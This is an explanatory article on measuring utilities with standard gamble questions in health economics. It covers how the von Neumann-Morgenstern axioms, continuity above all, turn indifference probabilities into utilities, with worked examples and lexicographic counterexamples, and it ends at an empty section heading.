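# Measuring utilities with lottery questions, and why the continuity axiom matters

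## What does a standard gamble ask, and what is it meant to measure?

A standard gamble is an interview question used to assign a number to how good or bad an outcome is for a particular person. The interviewer offers a choice between that outcome for certain and a gamble between something better and something worse, then changes the odds until the person has no preference either way. The probability of the better result at that point becomes the outcome's utility. Health economists use the method most, usually with full health as the better result and death as the worse. It comes from expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of choice under risk. According to the theory, a person who meets certain conditions chooses as if comparing the average utility of each option, weighted by probability.

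### One interview

Beusterien, Szabo and colleagues (2009) used a typical standard gamble in *Societal preference values for advanced melanoma health states in the United Kingdom and Australia*. Trained interviewers asked 140 members of the public to imagine living in a series of health states described to them. One was stable disease, in which a cancer patient is under treatment and the tumours have neither grown nor shrunk much. The respondent could stay in that state or take a gamble with probability p of full health and 1 − p of being dead. The interviewer moved p back and forth, a method called a ping-pong search, until the respondent found the two options equally good. That value of p is the indifference probability.

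De Boer, Stalmeier and colleagues (2002) describe the order of the offers more explicitly in *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*. They held similar interviews with patients who had had surgery for cancer of the oesophagus. The first offer was a 100% chance of perfect health, the second a 0% chance (certain death), the third a 95% chance, and so on.

A respondent considering stable disease might answer as follows. She takes the gamble at 100%, where it carries no risk, and keeps the disease at 0%. She then takes the gamble at 95%, keeps the disease at 10%, takes the gamble at 90%, and keeps the disease at 70%. At 80% she cannot choose, so the interviewer writes down 0.80. One can also read that number as a limit on risk, meaning that she would accept at most a 20% chance of death to be rid of the disease.

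Among Beusterien and colleagues' respondents, the average utility was 0.80 for stable disease, 0.88 for a partial response to treatment (tumours shrinking by more than half), and 0.52 for progressive disease.

Interviewers usually show the odds as well as naming them. Beusterien, Davies and colleagues (2010), in *Population preference values for treatment outcomes in chronic lymphocytic leukaemia*, used a wheel with two-colour pie charts. The software in *Cognitive impairment and preferences for current health* blackened faces in a grid of 100 to show the risk of dying. The interviewers in the leukaemia study also had people rank the health states before the gambles. They later dropped four of the 93 respondents, who had each given at least three illogical answers, such as valuing a state with an added side effect above the same state without it.

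The search can succeed only if the preference switches somewhere between certain death and certain cure. Expected utility theory needs an axiom to ensure this, though the assumption sounds harmless for most illnesses.

### Why a ranking is not enough

Asking people to rank the states would be much quicker, but a ranking can't show how strongly someone prefers one state to the next, and strength of preference matters whenever there is risk. In *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place on ...*, Wang, Jackson and colleagues (2025) had 40 patients rank nine cards showing possible results of breast reconstruction. It took four minutes on average and nobody had trouble with it.

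Suppose a patient with stable disease could try a drug that leads either to a partial response or to progressive disease. She ranks partial response first, stable disease second and progressive disease third, but this ranking doesn't determine whether she should take the drug if it works half the time. If her utilities equal the averages from the melanoma study, partial response is worth 0.88, stable disease 0.80 and progressive disease 0.52. The drug is then worth 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.70, which is less than 0.80, so she should decline. She should accept only if the chance of success is above about 78%. A second patient, who ranks the outcomes the same way but values stable disease at 0.60, should accept at anything above about 22%, including even odds.

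A lottery is a list of outcomes with a stated probability for each, where the probabilities sum to one. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* defines it formally as a probability measure over a set of outcomes. The drug and the gamble in the interview are both lotteries. A sure outcome is also a lottery, with a single entry at probability one. A person prefers one lottery to another if they would choose it when both are on offer, and is indifferent if they find the two equally good.

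An ordinal scale records only order, while a cardinal scale also records the relative sizes of the gaps. In the melanoma averages, the step from progressive to stable disease (0.28) is three and a half times the step from stable disease to partial response (0.08). On a cardinal scale, that ratio determines which risks are worth taking between the three states.

The zero and unit of a cardinal scale are free choices, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Health researchers put death at 0 and full health at 1. Someone who put them at 50 and 250 would get 226, 210 and 154 for the three melanoma states. The gaps would be 16 and 56, and their ratio would still be three and a half. A utility of 0.80 does not mean that stable disease is "80% as good" as full health, because that percentage would change with the choice of zero.

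Setting the utility of death at zero complicates the question when someone thinks a state is worse than death. Death is then the middle outcome, so the interviewer offers a choice between certain death and a gamble between full health and the bad state. *Use of Bayesian methods to model the SF-6D health state preference based data* describes this step for the SF-6D, a general classification of health states. If a person is indifferent when the chance of full health is q, expected utility gives the bad state a utility of −q/(1 − q), which is −9 when q = 0.9. The researchers recorded −q instead, here −0.9, so that no value could fall below −1, which means the published values below zero are partly a convention.

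### Two other ways to ask

The standard gamble fixes three outcomes (best, worst and the one in question) and varies the probability. The certainty-equivalence method instead fixes the lottery's outcomes and probabilities and varies the sure outcome. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, illustrate it with length of life. Their lottery gives an even chance of 80 years in perfect health or immediate death, which are assigned utilities of 1 and 0. If a person considers this lottery exactly as good as 30 years for certain, 30 years has a utility of 0.5. The certain lifespan that the person considers as good as an even chance of 30 years or immediate death then has a utility of 0.25. A few more such questions give enough points to draw a curve.

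This only works if the sure outcome comes in adjustable amounts, as years and money do. Stable melanoma does not, which is presumably one reason researchers who value described health states vary the probability instead. The two methods would yield the same utilities for a person who followed expected utility theory exactly and never made a mistake, but they yield systematically different utilities for real people.

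Direct rating uses no lottery. The interviewer fixes the two ends of a scale, and the person places each outcome between them. De Boer and colleagues used a visual analogue scale, a 100-millimetre line running from "worst imaginable health" to "perfect health", and had each patient mark it with a cross. The method is easy and quick. In the breast reconstruction study, rating took three minutes on average and the gamble took twelve, according to the paper's results section. The abstract gives five minutes for rating and 20 to 40 for the gamble.

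Wakker and Deneffe point out that even someone who follows expected utility theory perfectly has no reason to give ratings on the line that equal her utilities. Her ratings should come in the right order, but they could be any stretched or squeezed version of her utilities, because she never has to say how much risk she would take. De Boer and colleagues interviewed patients who gave their own current health an average of 0.77 on the line and 0.97 in the gamble. Only the second number directly reflects the risk they would take, which was on average about a 3% chance of death in exchange for perfect health.

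Ratings also depend heavily on which other outcomes are being rated. Wang and colleagues found that patients spread their cards from 0 to 100 until the interviewer added a card for death. Most patients then moved the surgical outcomes up towards 100, and 17 of 39 put all nine at or near the top.

### The four axioms

Treating an indifference probability as a utility requires a theorem, which assumes that a person's preferences between lotteries meet four conditions. A mixture of A and C is a lottery that yields A with some probability and C otherwise.

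- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a person who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, finds A at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some mixtures of A and C are better than B and some are worse.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with a third in equal proportion leaves the preference between them unchanged.

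In *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, a formalisation of the result, Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026) group the first two conditions as rationality. Rationality, continuity and independence are together necessary and sufficient for an expected utility function to exist. The standard gamble takes its theoretical basis from this theorem. The HTA Glossary's entry *standard gamble (SG)*, a reference for people who assess health technologies, defines the method as founded on these axioms.

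Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, a history of early attempts to measure utility, spells out a few demands that the short list leaves implicit. The respondent must understand the stated probabilities correctly, even awkward ones like 16.67%, and must not distort them to suit her temperament. She must also neither enjoy nor dislike gambling itself. A respondent who hates the idea of betting her life will give high answers in a standard gamble for reasons that have little to do with how bad the illness is.

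### From game theory to years of life

The axioms are named after the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The idea of averaging utilities goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth century. According to HET Website, von Neumann and Morgenstern's attempt in 1944 to derive the rule from people's preferences between lotteries was new. Early in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, they call their standpoint on utility "mainly opportunistic" and state that measuring it is not the problem they want to work on. The first edition had the axioms without the full proof, which they added in the second edition in 1947. According to Moscati, Jacob Marschak and others produced more transparent sets of axioms from 1950 onward.

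Frederick Mosteller, a statistician at Harvard, and a doctoral student, Philip Nogee, ran what was perhaps the first laboratory measurement of utility. *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (Mosteller and Nogee, 1951) reports on ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen who played a form of poker dice for small change. On each round, a player could keep his money or roll against a displayed hand. If he rolled, he won a stated sum if he beat the hand and lost 5 cents if he didn't.

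They set the utility of no change at 0 and of losing 5 cents at −1. If a player with a one-in-six chance of winning a prize is indifferent between playing and not playing, the prize has a utility of 5 for that player, because a sixth of 5 offsets five sixths of −1. They used seven different odds, which gave seven points on each player's utility curve.

Two of their decisions still matter. They fixed the odds and varied the prize because they thought people understood money better than probabilities, whereas the standard gamble fixes the prizes and varies the odds. They also inferred indifference from choices instead of asking people to report it. They offered a player the same gamble repeatedly and counted him as indifferent when he accepted it half the time. This method assumes that a person's preferences vary from one trial to the next, which the axioms do not allow.

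Mosteller and Nogee got utility curves for everyone except one undergraduate, whose choices were too erratic. The students mostly avoided risk, and the guardsmen mostly sought it. When Mosteller and Nogee used the curves to predict choices in more complicated gambles, they judged the predictions right in general direction but "not so good as might be hoped". Supporters of expected utility theory found this encouraging. Critics, including Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg, thought the results inconclusive or of little relevance outside the laboratory, which is understandable given that the experiment had only fifteen people playing for pennies.

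Health economists needed the method for a different purpose, to compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it. The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, measures both in one unit. To calculate QALYs, they multiply the years spent in each health state by the utility of that state and add the results. Six months in partial response followed by six months of progressive disease comes to 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.70 QALYs. The zero point of the utility scale can no longer be chosen freely. It must be death, because time spent dead must add nothing to the sum.

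The adding-up is an assumption beyond the four axioms. In the melanoma study, Beusterien and colleagues cite 1996 work by Richardson, Hall and Salkeld, who asked people to value a 16-year course of illness as a whole. The answer did not match the sum of the values people gave to its parts. Knowing that suffering and death lay ahead made the earlier, better years worth less to them.

### Where people use it now

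QALYs matter a great deal to the bodies that decide which treatments a health service should pay for, including Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and the Scottish Medicines Consortium. To obtain utilities, these bodies generally prefer the EQ-5D, a short all-purpose questionnaire with a published formula that turns its answers into a utility, over the standard gamble. The standard gamble is used when the questionnaire is unsuitable.

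Epileptic seizures are a clear case, since people can't fill in a form during one. In *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, Robinson, Breckons and colleagues (2025) estimated utilities for a trial of a drug meant to prevent seizures in people with brain tumours. They gave the gamble to 302 members of the public online. Each respondent saw a table of eleven choices rather than a ping-pong search. The risk of death fell from 100% to 0% in steps of ten percentage points, and respondents marked a preference or indifference in every row. The average utility of life with one mild seizure a year was 0.504.

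The main alternative was the time trade-off, in which people say how many years of life they would give up to spend the rest in full health. Robinson and colleagues chose the gamble because they thought risk would be easier to think about than trading away days, given how short and intermittent seizures are. Wang and colleagues advise against the gamble for everyday clinical use and recommend the rating line for busy consultations. Nine of their 40 patients had questions or concerns about the gamble procedure or its length.

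The method is also used outside medicine. Singpurwalla (2009), in *The Utility of Reliability and Survival*, began with a U.S. Marine Corps general who insisted that an amphibious landing vehicle be more than 99.9% reliable, which its design could not achieve. To measure how much a given level of reliability is worth to the person demanding it, Singpurwalla proposed asking them to choose between that reliability for certain and a gamble with a chance p of a vehicle that never fails and a chance 1 − p of one that always does. He thought it too hard for people to identify the exact p at which they were indifferent, so he had a military planner make a series of yes-or-no choices. He then fitted a statistical model and took the utility to be the p at which it gave even odds of accepting the gamble, much as Mosteller and Nogee had done with their dice players.

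## How do the axioms turn an indifference probability into a utility?

The respondent in the melanoma example takes the gamble at a 90% chance of full health and keeps her stable disease at 70%. For these three outcomes, the continuity axiom requires only that two such chances exist. The interviewer, however, records the chance at which she is indifferent. A short proof using all four axioms shows that there is such a chance. A further argument, which depends mainly on independence, shows that this number can be used to predict her choices between lotteries that nobody has asked her about.

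### Three versions of continuity

Write A ≻ B for "A is better than B", A ~ B for "A and B are equally good", and pA + (1 − p)C for the mixture with a chance p of A. Under the continuity axiom, whenever A ≻ B ≻ C there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that

pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C.

The words "strictly between" matter most. If p could be 1, the left half would only repeat that A is better than B. Because p must be less than 1, the left half means that A combined with some small enough risk of C is still better than B, however bad C is. Likewise, C combined with some small enough chance of A is still worse than B.

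Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, illustrates the continuity axiom with a choice between $1 for certain and a bet on a newly minted penny. The bet pays $2 unless all n flips land heads, in which case the person is executed. Anyone who satisfies the axiom must prefer the bet for some n. At 100 flips, only one of more than 10³⁰ possible sequences leads to execution, and Fishburn thinks many people would prefer the bet if n were large enough.

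This is the Archimedean version of the axiom, and two others are common. Heckerman's *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (1991) assumes that if A ≻ B ≻ C, then B ~ pA + (1 − p)C for some p. This is convenient for an interviewer, but it assumes the existence of the exact indifference probability that a standard gamble needs.

In 1953, the mathematicians I. N. Herstein and John Milnor published a version of the continuity axiom that uses closed sets. As stated in *A note on uncertainty and perception concerning measurable utility* (Qin and Shubik, 2015), it requires that, for any x, y and z, the probabilities at which a mixture of x and y is at least as good as z form a closed set, and so do the probabilities at which z is at least as good as the mixture. A closed set includes its boundary, so if a respondent finds the gamble at least as good as stable disease at 81%, 80.1%, 80.01% and so on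 down towards 80%, she must also find it at least as good at exactly 80%.

For anyone with complete preferences, the closed-set version implies the Archimedean one. Suppose A ≻ B, but every gamble between A and C with any risk of C is no better than B. The chance of A in those gambles can be arbitrarily close to 1, so the closed-set axiom implies that A itself, the gamble with chance exactly 1, is also no better than B. This contradicts A ≻ B. The same reasoning works as the chance of A approaches 0.

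Deriving the closed-set version of continuity from the Archimedean version also requires independence. In one of Fishburn's exercises, a person ranks mixtures of two prizes and treats rational probabilities differently from irrational ones. Nobody has preferences like that, but the ranking is complete, transitive and Archimedean. It violates independence, and no utility function can represent it, not even one that records only order.

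The three versions are equivalent when the other three axioms hold. Herstein and Milnor could use a weaker independence axiom because their version requires closed sets. They assumed only that if two lotteries are equally good, half-and-half mixtures of each with a third lottery are equally good too. In the lecture notes *Expected Utility*, Denti (2015) points out that the weaker axiom makes the theorem much harder to prove.

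Bauch (2024), in *Independence and indifferent points imply continuity*, proves that if a person's preferences satisfy independence, they are continuous exactly when some set of equally good lotteries spans a hyperplane, a flat slice one dimension smaller than the space of all lotteries. With three outcomes, the lotteries fill a triangle and the slice is a line, so two different lotteries that the person finds equally good are enough. One genuine indifference in a standard gamble would therefore establish continuity for its three outcomes, if the respondent satisfies independence.

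### Finding the indifference probability

Suppose A ≻ B ≻ C, and let G(p) be the gamble pA + (1 − p)C. In the interview, G(0.9) is a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of death.

Independence implies that a larger chance of A makes the gamble better. For example, a person who prefers A to C must also prefer G(0.9) to G(0.6). A two-thirds chance of playing G(0.9) and a one-third chance of C gives a 60% chance of A overall, so it is the same lottery as G(0.6). G(0.9) can be written as a two-thirds chance of G(0.9) and a one-third chance of G(0.9). The two lotteries share the two-thirds part, so by independence her preference between them must match her preference between G(0.9) and C. Independence also implies that she prefers G(0.9) to C, because G(0.9) replaces a 90% chance of C with a 90% chance of A. The same argument works for any p > q > 0, with q/p in place of two thirds.

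Let p* be the greatest lower bound of the set of probabilities at which the gamble is better than B. The set includes 1, because G(1) is A, which is better than B. If a respondent takes the gamble at every chance above 80% and at none below, p* is 0.80, whatever she does at exactly 80%. Since a larger chance of A is always better, the gamble is better than B whenever its chance of A is above p*, and never when it is below.

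By completeness, the gamble at p* is better than B, worse than B, or equally good. Continuity rules out the first two, so the gamble and B are equally good.

- Suppose G(p*) ≻ B. Since B ≻ C, continuity applies to G(p*), B and C, so the person can mix a small enough chance of C into G(p*) and still have something better than B. But the result is a gamble between A and C with a chance of A below p*, and no such gamble is better than B.
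- Suppose B ≻ G(p*). Since A ≻ B, continuity applies to A, B and G(p*), so she can mix a small enough chance of A into G(p*) and still have something worse than B. But the result has a chance of A above p*, and every such gamble is better than B.

The only remaining possibility is B ~ G(p*). No other probability gives indifference, because G(p) is better than G(p*) when p > p* and worse when p < p*, and by transitivity the same is true when G(p) is compared with B.

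The proof needs continuity to hold for lotteries as well as for the three original outcomes. Suppose a respondent takes every gamble with a risk of death below 20% and refuses all others. She takes the gamble with a 90% chance of full health and refuses the one with a 70% chance, so she passes the test for full health, stable disease and death. But she is never indifferent, because she refuses the gamble at 80% and takes every gamble above it. She fails the axiom when the 80% gamble replaces death as the worst option. She considers that gamble worse than stable disease, so some mixture of it with full health should also be worse. But every such mixture carries a risk of death below 20%, so she takes them all.

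HET Website gives the mirror image of this proof, starting from the least upper bound of the probabilities at which B is at least as good as the gamble. Denti gives a shorter proof using closed sets. By completeness, every probability from 0 to 1 belongs to at least one of two sets: those where the gamble is at least as good as B, and those where B is at least as good as the gamble. Both sets are closed and nonempty, and two such sets can't cover an interval without overlapping, so they must share a point. This version of the existence proof doesn't use independence, which is used only to show that the point is unique.

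### A point or a range

The respondent could not choose at 80%, and the interviewer recorded indifference. The completeness axiom allows this because it has no separate category for someone who can't compare the options. Denti observes that a person may be unable to rank two very different alternatives, and living with cancer and gambling on death seem to fit that description.

An interviewer could tell indifference from indecision by improving the odds a little. If the respondent is indifferent at 80%, she should take the gamble at 82%. If she can't choose at either 78% or 82%, she has a range of probabilities where the theorem requires a single one. Economists can describe such a person with a set of utility functions instead of one, an approach that Denti credits to Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok. She finds one lottery at least as good as another only when every function in the set gives it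 at least as high an expected utility. Her utilities for stable disease might range from 0.75 to 0.85.

But she can't give up completeness and keep everything else. Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018) show in *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* that if someone's preferences satisfy both the Archimedean and the closed-set versions of continuity, they can't be transitive without being complete, or complete without being transitive. Continuity, which looks like a technical condition about tiny changes in probability, can therefore determine whether a person may leave some comparisons open.

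People who fail to notice small differences may also find a lottery as good as each of a range of sums, which violates transitivity. In Fishburn's example, someone could find an even chance of $0 or $100 as good as $35 and also as good as $36, though she certainly prefers $36 to $35. Denti points out that if a person is indifferent between any two sums that differ by less than some small amount, transitivity implies that she is indifferent between nothing and a billion dollars.

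Heckerman defends transitivity with a money pump. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with the prize she started with. This is a good argument against circular preferences, but it is weaker against a respondent who can't tell an 80% gamble from an 81% one, since she has no reason to pay for any of the swaps.

Part of the theorem still holds for such people. Fishburn proves that with a finite number of outcomes and suitable versions of continuity and independence, there is a utility function that gives the higher expected utility to whichever lottery the person strictly prefers. But a lottery can have the higher expected utility without her preferring it, because she may have no preference between the two.

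### Replacing outcomes with gambles

The independence axiom lets p*, the answer to one question, serve as a utility. If B ~ G(p*), a person who satisfies the axioms can replace B with G(p*) in any lottery that contains B, and the new lottery is exactly as good to her as the old one. She can do the same for every other outcome until only the best and worst remain.

Suppose a respondent gives indifference probabilities of 0.6 for progressive disease and 0.9 for stable disease, on a scale where death has utility 0 and full health has utility 1. She must choose between an operation and a drug.

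| Outcome | Indifference probability | Chance with the operation | Chance with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full health | 1 | 70% | 0% |
| Stable disease | 0.9 | 0% | 70% |
| Progressive disease | 0.6 | 10% | 30% |
| Death | 0 | 20% | 0% |

We can start with the drug, which gives her a 70% chance of stable disease and a 30% chance of progressive disease. She can replace stable disease with a gamble that gives a 90% chance of full health and otherwise death, and progressive disease with a similar gamble that gives a 60% chance of full health. Her overall chance of full health is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81, and her chance of death is 0.19. She finds the drug exactly as good as this combined gamble, even though the drug itself can neither cure nor kill her.

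For the operation, the 70% chance of full health stays as it is, the chance of progressive disease adds 0.1 × 0.6, and death adds nothing, for a total of 0.76. Both treatments are now equivalent to gambles between full health and death. She has to prefer the larger chance of full health, so she should take the drug.

These two sums are expected utilities. In general, if a lottery yields outcomes with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and their indifference probabilities are u₁, …, uₙ, the lottery is as good as a gamble with a chance of p₁u₁ + … + pₙuₙ of the best outcome. We average the indifference probabilities this way because they are themselves chances, and this is the ordinary rule for combining chances in two stages.

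Fishburn applies the same procedure to a builder bidding for a job that will cost him $200,000. The builder's utility scale runs from 0 for a loss of $10,000 to 1 for a profit of $100,000. He finds a profit of $10,000 as good as an even chance of the two extremes, and $50,000 as good as an 80% chance of the better one and a 20% chance of the worse, so those profits have utilities of 0.5 and 0.8. Work is scarce, and he would be just as happy to lose $10,000 on the job as to go without it, so losing the bid also has a utility of 0. For each possible bid, Fishburn multiplies the estimated chance of winning by the utility of the resulting profit. The product is highest for a bid of about $206,000, so Fishburn can identify the best bid without asking the builder to compare any two bids directly.

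Heckerman's version of the axioms, adapted from the decision analyst Ronald Howard, makes the separate steps easier to see. It replaces the independence axiom in the four-axiom list with substitutability (a person can swap an outcome for an equally good lottery) and monotonicity (a larger chance of the better prize is better). Another axiom, decomposability, lets a person reduce a two-stage lottery to a single list of probabilities.

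The four-axiom version builds decomposability into its definition of a lottery. Two procedures that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities count as the same lottery, even if one takes longer. Fishburn concedes that the two may feel different, since a two-stage process might be more exciting. Jacob Marschak makes a similar distinction in *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility* (1950), where his postulates are compatible with gambling but not with a "love of danger".

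### A number without independence

According to the HET Website, von Neumann and Morgenstern's original 1944 list had no explicit independence axiom. The version with four axioms follows later work by N. E. Jensen. Fishburn reports that many people now regard independence as the core of the theory, because without it "the 'expectation' part of expected utility vanishes". People often violate independence in experiments, so it matters what an interviewer would learn from someone who satisfies only the other three axioms.

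In an example from *Pure Risk* (Dillenberger and Lu, 2026), a man finds a holiday in Rome as good as $3,000, New York as good as $2,950, and Barcelona as good as $2,800. He is risk-neutral about money, so he values a money lottery at its average payout. A standard gamble with $3,000 as the best outcome and $2,800 as the worst would give New York an indifference probability of 0.75, because $2,950 is three quarters of the way from $2,800 to $3,000. Rome would get 1 and Barcelona 0. An even chance of Rome or Barcelona should then have a utility of 0.5, so he should choose New York instead.

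In fact he prefers the lottery, because he tolerates more risk with cities than with money. Dillenberger and Lu build a model in which a person follows expected utility within each kind of prize but may treat risk differently for different kinds. With the numbers they choose for this man, an even chance of Rome or Barcelona is worth about 0.84 on the money scale, above New York's 0.75.

If the interviewer had used Rome and Barcelona as the best and worst outcomes, the answer under expected utility would still be 0.75, because the man considers them exactly as good as the $3,000 and $2,800 they replace. In the model, the answer is 0.75 to the fourth power, or about 0.32.

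The man's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and both interviews would yield a single clear indifference point. Only a further choice would reveal a problem. Continuity ensures that an indifference probability exists, and independence ensures that it still applies in other lotteries. A clear answer to one standard gamble is therefore weak evidence that the answer is a utility.

### What the scale leaves open

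Any scale that predicts choices by averaging must respect the indifference B ~ p*A + (1 − p*)C. If v is such a scale, then

v(B) = v(C) + p*[v(A) − v(C)].

Once someone has chosen numbers for the worst and best outcomes, the formula determines the utility of every outcome between them. Any two scales that work can therefore differ only in their zero and unit. If u is one such scale, any other scale v has the form v = au + b, with a greater than 0.

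In the example of the operation and the drug, setting a = 50 and b = −20 gives death a utility of −20, progressive disease 10, stable disease 25 and full health 30. The drug still has the higher expected utility, at 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 10 = 20.5, compared with 0.7 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 18 for the operation.

Squaring the utilities keeps the four outcomes in the same order, at 0, 0.36, 0.81 and 1, but it moves the operation ahead of the drug. The drug is then worth 0.675 and the operation 0.736.

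The formula also works for outcomes beyond the two ends of the scale. If full health is as good as an 80% chance of something better and a 20% chance of death, the better outcome has a utility of 1/0.8 = 1.25. The same algebra gives the negative utilities of states worse than death. A theorem about all possible lotteries needs this step because there may be no best or worst outcome to fix the ends of the scale.

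The theorem doesn't link one person's scale to another's. Suppose a second patient gives progressive disease 0.8 and stable disease 0.9, where the first gave 0.6 and 0.9, and a clinic can move only one of them from progressive to stable disease. The first patient would gain 0.3 and the second 0.1. Multiplying all of the second patient's utilities by four would raise her gain to 0.4 without changing any of her choices, so the clinic can't use these numbers to tell which patient would benefit more.

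We can't tell from their answers which scaling is right, because each answer compares lotteries for one person. Researchers who set death at 0 and full health at 1 for everyone, and then average the results, are adding their own judgement that the distance from death to full health counts equally for each person. That judgement doesn't come from the axioms, though it may be a fair rule for a public health service.

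Qin and Shubik explain what equal gaps on a single person's scale mean in terms of choice. The step from w up to x equals the step from y up to z when an even chance of x or y is as good as an even chance of z or w. This doesn't imply that the two improvements would feel equally large, because none of the four axioms is about intensity of feeling.

Qin and Shubik argue that the felt differences must match the utility differences if the person's comparisons of intensity obey three further axioms, which they take from Lloyd Shapley. Their proof has a gap because they assume that any function that ranks lotteries in the right order must be u with a new zero and unit. This is true only of functions that also value each lottery at the probability-weighted average of its prizes' values. Someone whose felt differences matched the differences between the squares of her utilities would satisfy all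 the axioms, but her felt differences wouldn't match her utility differences. Qin and Shubik suspect that the match doesn't hold in practice.

### What each axiom contributes

The table sets out what each axiom supplies, and the sign of trouble an interviewer might see if a respondent violated that axiom.

| Axiom | What it supplies | What the interviewer would see if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | An answer to every comparison, so that indifference is all that remains once neither option is better | The respondent can't choose over a whole range of chances, and slightly better odds don't help |
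| Transitivity | Consistency between answers, so that only one probability can match the sure outcome | She finds stable disease as good as the gamble at 80% and at 85%, yet prefers the gamble at 85%; or her choices go round in a circle |
| Continuity | A chance at which the gamble and the sure outcome are equally good | She refuses the gamble at every chance short of certainty, or switches abruptly without ever being indifferent |
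| Independence | A larger chance of the best outcome is always better, and the indifference probability still applies inside other lotteries | Often nothing unusual in a single standard gamble; the trouble appears when the best and worst outcomes change, or when her utilities fail to predict a new choice |

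## What if no probability makes a person indifferent?

The search for an indifference probability can fail in three ways. A respondent may refuse to risk her life for a small gain at any odds. She may value certainty so highly that she switches from refusing the gamble to accepting it without being indifferent at any point. Or she may be unable to choose over a range of odds. An interviewer would usually write down a number in each case, and nobody could tell from the number alone which failure had occurred.

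### Refusing any risk of death

Suppose a respondent prefers full health to mild lifelong hay fever, and prefers hay fever to death. Instead of the hay fever, the interviewer offers her a gamble with a 95% chance of full health and a 5% chance of death, then raises the chance of full health to 99% and 99.9%. She refuses each time, and would refuse even a one-in-a-trillion risk of death. She accepts only at 100%, when the cure is certain.

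She has a lexicographic preference, meaning that she ranks options by one concern and uses any other only to break ties. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their second letter only when the first letters match. She compares options by the chance of survival and considers hay fever only when those chances are equal.

The interviewer would record a ceiling answer, a utility at or near 1. A utility of exactly 1 would mean hay fever is as good as full health, which she denies. A utility of 0.999 would mean she accepts any risk of death below one in a thousand, which she also denies. Any other utility b below 1 has the same problem, because expected utility theory predicts that she will take a gamble whose chance of full health is halfway between b and 1, and she won't.

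A ceiling answer is weak evidence that someone violates continuity, because people who satisfy all four axioms can give one too. In Robinson and colleagues' seizure study, the smallest risk of death above zero was 10%, so anyone who valued a state above 0.9 should have refused every risky gamble in the table.

The opposite case violates the other half of the axiom. A dying patient might prefer any chance of a cure, even 0.001%, to a few comfortable months for certain, and refuse the gamble only when the chance is zero. The interviewer would record a utility at or near 0 for the comfortable months, although the patient considers them better than immediate death.

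Even if we drop the rule that utilities must be averaged, numbers can't represent the preferences of the woman with hay fever. Suppose we could give every lottery one number, calculated however we like, so that the lotteries she prefers get higher numbers. For each chance of survival s between 0 and 1, take two lotteries, one in which the survivor has full health and one in which the survivor has hay fever. She prefers the first, so there is a gap between the two numbers. Since she prefers any lottery with a higher chance of survival, the gaps for different values of s can't overlap. Each gap contains at least one fraction, a ratio of two whole numbers, and no two gaps contain the same fraction. But there are more values of s between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the numbering is impossible.

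This is a version of the standard result that lexicographic orderings of points on a plane have no real-valued utility function. Rizza (2015) shows that such orderings have utility functions if the values can come from a number system larger than the real numbers.

### Lists of numbers

A simpler solution is to give each outcome a list of numbers. Nakamura credits the mathematician Melvin Hausner with first extending von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory this way in 1954. In *Lexicographic choice under uncertainty*, Blume and colleagues calculate a lottery's expected utility separately for each position in the list. The person prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility at the first position where the two lotteries differ.

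The respondent with hay fever needs two positions, one for survival and one for health. The interviewer can fill the second by running a standard gamble with severe asthma, rather than death, as the worst outcome. Suppose the respondent is indifferent between hay fever and a gamble with a 70% chance of full health and a 30% chance of severe asthma.

| Outcome | Survival | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Full health | 1 | 1 |
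| Mild hay fever | 1 | 0.7 |
| Severe asthma | 1 | 0 |
| Death | 0 | 0 |

A gamble that gives full health with probability p and death otherwise has the list (p, p), and hay fever has (1, 0.7). Whenever p is below 1, the person prefers hay fever because its first number is higher. At p = 1 the first numbers are equal, and the person prefers full health because its second number is higher.

The lists also show how extreme her preference is. Suppose one treatment gives a 99% chance of full health and a 1% chance of death, so its list is (0.99, 0.99). Another gives a 99.1% chance of severe asthma and a 0.9% chance of death, so its list is (0.991, 0). She chooses the second, accepting near-certain asthma to lower her risk of death by a tenth of a percentage point. She would do the same if it lowered her risk by only a millionth of a percentage point.

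Her preferences satisfy every axiom except continuity. She can compare any two lists, and her comparisons never form a cycle. Independence also holds, because mixing two lotteries with the same third one shrinks every difference between their lists by the same factor, so the first position where they differ still favours the same lottery. Continuity therefore can't be derived from the other three axioms.

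Some people may need more than two positions, and Hausner's axioms allow infinitely many. Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) gives a more direct derivation and explains where the levels come from. He sorts the intervals between better and worse lotteries into classes, which make up the hierarchy. In the example, the interval from hay fever to full health and the interval from death to hay fever are in different classes, because no chance of curing the hay fever makes up for any risk of death.

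Interviewers sometimes use a chained gamble, in which an intermediate outcome replaces death and a second question converts the result to the full scale. Here, chaining would hide the information in the second column. When asked about severe asthma with death as the worst outcome, the respondent refuses every risk, so the interviewer records 1. Converting hay fever then gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1, and every outcome she could survive gets the same utility as full health.

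### A jump at certainty

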